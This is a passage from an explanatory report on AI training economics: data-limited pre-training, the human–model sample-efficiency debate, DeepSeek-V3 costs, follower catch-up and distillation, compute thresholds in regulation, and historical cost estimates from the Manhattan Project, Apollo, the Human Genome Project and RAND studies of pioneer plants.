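Under the formula, extra epochs never make a model worse. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text (overfitting). Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs but expected that better training methods could prevent it.

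### Plentiful compute and scarce data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for such methods. They argued that data will become the scarcer resource, because pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows about 3%. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

With standard methods, both extra epochs and extra parameters eventually made the loss worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The solution was much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew:

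L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough, and the estimated limit as more were added was 3.27. The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match ensembling with no limit on the number or size of the models.

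This saves data by using more compute. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and it was trained on the text eight times. Its training took about 1,100 times the compute of a single pass with a model of the recommended size, before any ensembling. Running the result need not take much compute, however, because a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

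The 5.17-fold figure compares two estimated limits that nobody can reach, and the prediction that it will hold for larger datasets comes from fitted curves. But the same approach also worked for further training of an existing model on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens produced better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

Other researchers have also studied training with limited data and abundant compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, almost the reverse of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and practically unlimited compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise holds the unique text fixed and looks for the lowest loss at each model size, without limiting compute.

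The design of the model may matter too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the formula for repeated text to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore missing or corrupted tokens. The diffusion models performed better when data was scarce.

### Text and problems made by machines

In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues reported that training on model-generated text had given mixed results. Models trained repeatedly on such text can lose information about how people write and produce more uniform, less realistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

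Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of model-written attempts. The developer needed relatively little human data but had to pay for the compute to generate and check the attempts.

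Researchers have also found ways to get more out of ordinary text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a method by Yang and colleagues (2025) that finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one from the other. The model then produces new documents on the same themes. Adding these documents to the training data achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique text would have given.

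The essay also describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model without human text, on patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model had to work out each rule from examples. Later training on web text, mathematics or code was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Unlike ensembling, this saved both data and compute.

### The gap between models and people

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs less data to reach the same ability. In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than language models.

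Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words per hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that the best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model's training data is a million times a person's only if it reaches 200 trillion tokens. The largest training set that *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists for an open model is 40 trillion tokens, or 200,000 times a person's.

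Much of the debate is about what to count as a person's training data. People also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel estimates that this sensory input amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still leave a gap of a few hundredfold or more between people and models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* instead estimates the information that the eyes send to the brain, and concludes that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much data as the largest open text collections for training models contain.

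Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people smart. Steven Byrnes made the same point in the essay's discussion and added that a fair comparison would also count images models train on.

Evolution may have given people a head start. Patel doubts it could have supplied anything like a trained model, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and the best models take up terabytes. But evolution could have provided good learning rules and goals. Patel also points out that even after general training, models need a great deal of data for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

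The essay on LessWrong stresses what people learn before they start a task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under 2. Trained models also adapt quickly in some cases, and can often use a new notation after one example. A direct reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the number but objects that it measures "the wrong loop".

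Size is another possible explanation. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models. But Patel calculates from the Chinchilla formula that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. With the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving for Chinchilla is about 7-fold. This limit applies to training with a single pass through the text, and Kim and colleagues have shown that other methods can do better. Still, factors of 7 and 5 are far smaller than a million.

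### Two conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes thinks a much better learning algorithm remains to be found, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip could then train an AI with human-level abilities. As evidence that something is missing, Byrnes notes that nobody can give a general learning algorithm 18 years' worth of videos, books and games, then 30 hours of driving practice, and get a competent driver. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, concludes that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to make AI learn as efficiently as people do.

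*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes both conclusions, arguing that familiar methods could close most of the gap. These include larger models, synthetic data and learned simulations in which a system practises before acting. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model of its environment, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, but did very badly on some of the others. In the discussion below the essay, its author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving.

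Most of these methods, like ensembling, use more compute for each piece of data. The essay therefore predicts that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer chip could supply. If that is right, the data needed could fall a lot while the compute needed stayed the same or rose. Byrnes bases his low compute estimate mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do, and partly on sample efficiency.

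Byrnes also sees no conflict with Bouchard on this point. An undiscovered method could make human-level AI very cheap to train, even though the methods known today could not produce it at any affordable price. The size of this cost difference is little help in predicting when someone will find such a method.

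## The cost of being first and the cost of following

A developer who learns a cheaper way to train models can build the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. Followers often choose to spend less. The leading companies build better models, and they usually raise their budgets as well, because better models bring in more revenue. The cost of reproducing an existing ability therefore falls while the cost of developing the newest abilities rises.

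*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs to cheaper computation and to better algorithms, which need less of it. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third, and the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold. If the leader spent $100 million on a model last year, matching that model now costs $100 million / (1.3 × 3), or about $26 million. The leader meanwhile spends $240 million on its next model.

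A follower with a fraction f of the leader's budget, who knows all the same methods, is then t years behind, where

(1.3 × 3 × 2.4)^t = 1 / f

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by about one year. The lag would be a year and a half if the compute requirement fell only 1.5-fold a year, and eight months if it fell tenfold. Real followers don't know everything the leaders know, which lengthens the lag, but they can sometimes learn directly from the leaders' models.

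### What the leaders spend

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This cost includes energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, and came to $40 million for GPT-4. Acquiring that hardware cost about $800 million, so a company that has to buy its chips needs far more money upfront than the run itself costs. If costs kept growing at the same rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

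GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, roughly fit this trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The trend predicts about $220 million, or roughly $440 million using cloud rental prices, which gave estimates about twice as high on average.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning brought the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. Pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49% of the total cost.

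Spending data from three companies suggest a larger multiple for compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The companies therefore spent between 4 and 10 times as much on all research compute as on final runs. The two sets of multiples are not strictly comparable, because a company's total includes research for future models. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

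A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, even though Z.ai spent $216 million and OpenAI spent $5 billion. Without its Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

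According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 alone came to almost $10 billion. That is a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in all of 2025 were about $9.7 billion. It also reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

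These totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as training costs. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models. Revenue helps explain how the budgets can grow so fast. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

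In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million, assuming that chips rent for $2 an hour. It counted 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections to one another.

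Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but the reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours from standard scaling formulas. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the chips could complete in the reported time at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. That fraction is near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for this chip, but DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

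The $5.6 million is the rental value of one successful run. It leaves out:

- earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek explicitly excluded
- any failed runs along the way (the final run itself never had to return to an earlier saved state)
- salaries
- the purchase of a cluster of 2,048 chips, since the assumed rent covers less than two months of use
- the development of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which V3 learned from during post-training

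If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek's total research compute would cost about $25 million to $45 million, excluding staff.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, is a useful comparison because Meta also published its chip-hours. Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance comparable to or worse than V3's.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
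|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

V3 took about an eleventh of the other model's chip-hours and had about an eleventh of its active parameters. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the reduction in operations came from using a sparse model instead of a dense one. This comparison is fairer than comparing V3's $5.6 million with an American company's yearly budget, because both chip-hour figures cover only final training.

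### How quickly followers catch up

After someone first demonstrates an ability, the training compute needed to match it falls each year by a factor called the catch-up rate. This rate can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the ability is possible, may have heard how the leader achieved it, and can train on text from the leader's model.

The highest figure in the range given by *The Closing Window*, 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores, each an average of ten benchmarks, from the company Artificial Analysis. Like Ho, Denain and colleagues, Scher then drew lines on a graph, with one line for every five points of capability score.

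The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores with better data fell 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Without the 30,000-fold line, which was for models scoring at least 45, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, explained most of the result. If the first model to reach a score wasted a lot of compute, the next one will look like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached the same score band as Grok 3 with much less compute, but it came out only about a week later, too soon for new methods to explain the difference. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold,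 and the critic withdrew the claim.

Newer developers may also have trained more for these particular benchmarks. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so compute moved from training to answering counts as a saving. In one of Scher's examples, a Qwen model beat its predecessor from seven and a half months earlier with a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens.

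Despite their argument, Scher and the critic made fairly similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a score of 65, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold. Both thought a threefold estimate was too low for catch-up.

### Learning from a model that someone else paid for

Distillation now usually means training a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, though the term once meant training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The answers show the student how to work through a problem, so it doesn't have to learn this by trial and error.

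Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews how much compute this saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and several factors of ten on a mathematics benchmark. Across a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks that savings of several-fold are possible, but calls the evidence patchy. The student also loses more as it gets smaller:

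| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the usual count of training compute covers only the student. Suppose a teacher takes 10^25 FLOP to train and a student that nearly matches it takes 10^24. The requirement appears to have fallen tenfold if only the student is counted, but a developer without a teacher would still need 10^25 FLOP to train one.

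Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would make little difference. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating them with R1 would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over 10,000 times as much.

Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A follower who can use the teacher only has to pay for its answers, so Scher kept distilled models in the data. An estimate of how much compute the world needs to reach an ability for the first time has to include the teacher's training compute. In terms of R(A, K), the follower has gained a new resource, access to the teacher, as well as new knowledge. The follower could lose that access, because leading companies can keep their best models to themselves or sell access only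 to selected customers.

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling from its Claude models. It said MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks could have yielded 100 billion tokens.

Followers can also reimplement published or rumoured ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. But leaders can copy followers too, and they keep advancing while followers run the new training. Epoch AI concludes that these methods probably don't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, although distillation narrows the gap severalfold.

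### Falling prices and rising bills

Users of AI models see a similar gap between the cost of old and new abilities. *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens a model processed by the price per token. Among models offering the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier estimates of the decline in the price per token ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, but newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question.

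Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips, and part may come from competition forcing companies to accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of competition, *The Price of Progress* looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware costs leaves the part due to algorithms, which here includes better data and distillation. The table applies this method to the published rates and attributes the remaining difference between all models and open-weight models to competition.

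| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms and data | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The algorithmic part is almost the same for both benchmarks, but it depends on the choice of models. The figure for GPQA Diamond drops from 3.2 to 0.85 if every open-weight model is included, not only those offering the best value, which would mean that costs rose slightly. The researchers argue that many of the added models were built for other goals, such as speed. The hardware figure also differs slightly from its source. The calculation assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the cited source's title refers to performance per dollar improving by 30%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.5.

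Prices fell fastest for the strongest models. The price of achieving a score in the highest band on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model at any given time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. Holding the price constant cut the measured rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only 14% in mathematics and 12% in software engineering. Progress in those two areas therefore depended less on spending more for each answer.

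### Models that slip under a compute threshold

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check that nobody exceeds an agreed limit, and list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit on operations.

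A rule that applies to training runs above 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, even though V3 was at least as capable on many tests. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a developer could reach that threshold for about $17 million in GPU rental.

If the first model with some ability takes R FLOP to train, the limit is T and the requirement falls by a factor f each year, then the ability becomes available below the limit after

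t = ln(R / T) / ln f

years. With T at 10^25 FLOP, the two ends of the range in *The Closing Window* give very different answers:

| Compute used by the first model | Years until others can match it below 10^25 FLOP, at 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6.3 | 1.7 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a government would have years to write new rules for an ability that first appeared at 10^27 FLOP, but little more than one year if it falls sixtyfold a year. The higher rate includes distillation, so it applies best when followers can use the leader's model or its outputs.

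Extending the higher rate very far would be unwise. Scher's data cover only about two and a half years, and most of the individual lines cover much less. Three years of 60-fold reductions a year would cut a requirement of 10^25 FLOP to about 5 × 10^19, which a single H800 could complete in under two days at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Threefold reductions a year over the same period would leave a requirement of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a ninth of what DeepSeek used for V3.

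A fixed compute limit can still cover the first model to reach a new ability, since the leaders' largest training runs usually use far more compute than the followers'. As budgets grow, more models will cross the limit. But it won't cover later models that reach the same ability with less compute, and these may come from developers that regulators know less about.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* therefore argues that an effective international limit would also need restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. According to the paper, algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, and limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model.

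Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If its developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, others can use the model without doing any training that a compute limit would cover.

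## Cost estimates in large engineering programmes

Engineers in other fields have also had to plan for things nobody had built before, and their records can be used to test whether estimates fall as understanding improves. Estimates of physical requirements, such as the mass of uranium needed for a bomb, have been both too high and too low. The first success has usually cost more than early estimates. The cost of each further copy has fallen for many products, but not for all.

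### How much uranium a bomb needs

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that keeps the reaction going. For a bare sphere of a given material at a given density, this amount is fixed.

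In May 1939, the French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of uranium's critical mass, about 40 tonnes, or 12 tonnes if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Reed points out in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that these figures were for natural uranium oxide. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Estimates later fell from tonnes to kilograms mostly because they were for uranium-235 instead of natural uranium.

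Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was only 600 grams. Their main error was in the fission cross-section, the effective target area of a nucleus for a neutron. They assumed 10 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres), but the best value today is about 1.2. In their method, the critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross-section, so this error alone reduced their result by a factor of about 500. With the right cross-section, they would have got about 300 kilograms, more than six times the actual critical mass, because they also ignored scattering and assumed too low a density.

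A published measurement implied a cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, noticed that this conflicted with Frisch and Peierls's guess of 10 barns. He suspected that the true value lay in between and started new measurements in Liverpool. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, a 2024 paper, argues that 10 barns was still a reasonable guess at the time.

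Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, a history by Mark Chadwick of the Los Alamos laboratory, traces the later estimates for a bare sphere of uranium-235:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
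| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 30 kg, plus or minus 15 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 60 kg |
| 1943 | Hans Bethe | 83 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

Better understanding raised the estimate of how much material an atomic bomb needed about a hundredfold between 1940 and 1943. According to Mark Chadwick, the mood at Los Alamos swung between depression and elation as the estimate went up and down.

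The Los Alamos scientists calculated the critical radius from

r = (π / √3) × f / (n × √((ν − 1) × σ_F × σ_T))

Here n is the number of atoms per unit volume, ν is the average number of neutrons released per fission, σ_F is the fission cross-section and σ_T is a combined cross-section for fission and most other collisions. The correction factor f is 1 / (1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T). The mass grows as the cube of the radius, so moderate errors in the inputs become large errors in the mass.

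Oppenheimer's inputs from April 1943 give 77 kilograms in this formula, although he reported 60, perhaps because of an arithmetic slip. Replacing only his fission cross-section with today's value raises the result to 119 kilograms, while replacing only his number of neutrons per fission lowers it to 40. The two errors largely cancelled, which Mark Chadwick calls a lucky coincidence. An estimate can therefore be nearly right while its inputs are still wrong, and correcting only one input can make the estimate worse.

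Los Alamos had to rely on such calculations because it had almost no enriched uranium. Metal spheres began to arrive in October 1944, and larger ones followed in April 1945. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes the direct experiments the spheres made possible.

One improvement in method, surrounding the sphere with a neutron reflector, reduced the amount of uranium a bomb needed. A reflector typically cuts the critical mass to a little less than half. The changes in the table, by contrast, corrected estimates of a quantity that had stayed the same.

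### Heisenberg's conflicting figures

Werner Heisenberg was the leading theorist in Germany's wartime uranium research. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) describes an anonymous report to the German army from spring 1942, probably based on Heisenberg's work, that put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. The chemist Otto Hahn remembered Heisenberg giving the figure as 50 kilograms. But when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, while interned at Farm Hall in England, he doubted the news because he thought the Americans would have needed two tonnes. Eight days later, he gave his fellow internees a correct theory of the bomb.

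Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, concluded that Heisenberg was still relying on a pre-war estimate and had never worked seriously on a weapon. Other researchers have suggested Heisenberg was hiding what he knew. Gottstein, who worked at Heisenberg's institute and writes sympathetically about him, thinks he had probably just forgotten a rough figure from three years earlier.

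The German range of 10 to 100 kilograms lies within the American committee's range of 2 to 100, so the estimated mass does not explain why only the American government went ahead. According to Gottstein, the German authorities dropped the idea in 1942 because producing the material would have taken too much industrial effort and too many years.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

Early American cost estimates covered different parts of the work. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, expected in December 1941 to spend four or five million dollars on basic physics, engineering plans and pilot plants, excluding the full-scale factories. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, wrote in his memoir that in September 1942 the whole project was "not expected to involve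 as much as $100 million altogether" (excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week*, 2025).

Three months later, in December, Bush sent President Roosevelt a report that itemised $500 million. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, puts the government's eventual investment at over $2 billion, more than 20 times the September figure and four times the December one. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending through August 1945 as $20 billion in 1996 dollars.

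Much of the money went on pursuing several methods at once. In 1941, the MAUD Committee had recommended a single method of making bomb material, gaseous diffusion of uranium, and rejected the alternatives. The committee expected a bomb in about two years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but it took four. The Americans built gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic and plutonium plants at the same time because they could not tell which would work. Even then, their first design for a plutonium bomb failed because a contaminant in the plutonium released too many stray neutrons, and they had to develop a much more difficult design.

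A physicist who knew the correct critical mass in 1940 could not have worked out from it that the Manhattan Project would cost $2 billion. The cost depended mainly on how to produce the fissile material, and nobody had yet done that on an industrial scale.

### Apollo and the human genome

Apollo came much closer to its budget. NASA's early estimate for landing people on the Moon was about $20 billion, and it later reported a final cost of $25.4 billion, about 27% more before adjusting for inflation. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had added a large margin to the engineers' figures before presenting them. The programme also had an unusually clear goal: to land a person on the Moon and return them safely by the end of the decade.

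The Human Genome Project cost less than planned. Its organisers expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years from 1990. The project finished in 2003, two years early, and the US National Human Genome Research Institute gives its final cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. However, the finished sequence covered about 92% of the genome, and other researchers completed the rest in 2022. Leaving the hardest parts out of the target helped keep the project within its budget.

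The unit cost then fell much further. By the institute's figures, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in May 2022, an average fall of nearly 1.8-fold a year. The cost fell much faster between late 2007 and mid-2011, from about $7 million to about $10,000, as new kinds of sequencing machine took over. Later laboratories could also match short fragments of DNA against the sequence that the original project had produced, so they benefited from its expensive work, much as a developer benefits from someone else's larger model when distilling a smaller one from it.

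### Cost growth in pioneer plants

Famous projects are a poor sample because people remember them for unusual reasons. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the research organisation RAND Corporation, more systematically collected confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had tried at commercial scale. The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 of the plants.

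They compared each estimate with the final cost, after adjusting for inflation, changes in planned output, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

| Class of estimate | Accuracy that planners normally expected | Average estimate, as share of actual cost | Range of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (during research and development) | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| 1 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
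| 2 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| 3 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| 4 (engineering largely complete) | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The earliest estimates of a plant's cost were on average about half the actual cost. Even the last estimates were too low on average, although planners had expected them to be too high as often as too low. As the engineers learned more about a plant, its estimated cost usually rose.

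Firms often blamed inflation and other outside events. Merrow and colleagues found that these accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate. Two other factors mattered more: how much of the plant used unproven technology, and how well the firm had defined the project, including its site and engineering. They fitted this formula to the ratio of estimated to actual cost:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.0030P − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.0011D − kU

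P is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on commercially unproven technology. I is a score from 0 to 5 for problems with impurities during development, S is the number of linked steps in the process, and D is a percentage score for how detailed the estimate is. U measures how poorly defined the project is, from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). The coefficient k is 0.040 for a process demonstrated at or near commercial scale and 0.064 for one still in research and development.

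For example, two plants might each have six steps and a detail score of 36%, which are typical values in the sample. The first uses only proven technology, has no impurity problems and is fully defined. The formula gives it a ratio of about 1.01, so its estimate should be almost exactly right. The second is still in research and development, with 60% of its estimated cost in unproven technology, an impurity score of 3 and a definition score of 7. Its ratio is about 0.41, so it would cost nearly two and a half times its estimate.

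The formula explained 83% of the variation in the sample and came within 15 percentage points for 94% of the estimates. However, Merrow and colleagues fitted it to those same estimates and warned against applying the exact coefficients to other plants. Both main factors can be measured early, so a planner can know that an estimate is unreliable long before knowing the true cost.

Between 7 and 12 months after start-up, about half the plants were also running below 85% of their design capacity, the usual minimum goal, and 23% were running at half capacity or less. A plant at half capacity has nearly twice the planned capital cost per unit of output, even if it was built within budget. The number of unproven steps was closely associated with poor performance.

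An earlier RAND report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), linked estimation errors across several kinds of system to the same two factors and to changes in what a project was meant to deliver.

### Forecasting from past overruns

More ordinary projects can also exceed their cost estimates. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects and found that actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates. The average was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames over-optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want a project approved. Critics reply that comparing the final cost with an early estimate treats every later change to the project as an error.

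Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past projects, collects their overruns and adjusts the new estimate to match. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004, railway planners added 40% to the estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

The forecaster doesn't need to know what will go wrong to use this method, but does need a suitable reference class. For a project estimated at $1 billion, the average road overrun suggests a final cost of $1.2 billion. RAND's average for early-stage estimates of pioneer plants suggests about $2 billion, and one standard deviation covers roughly $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion.

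### Costs after the first success

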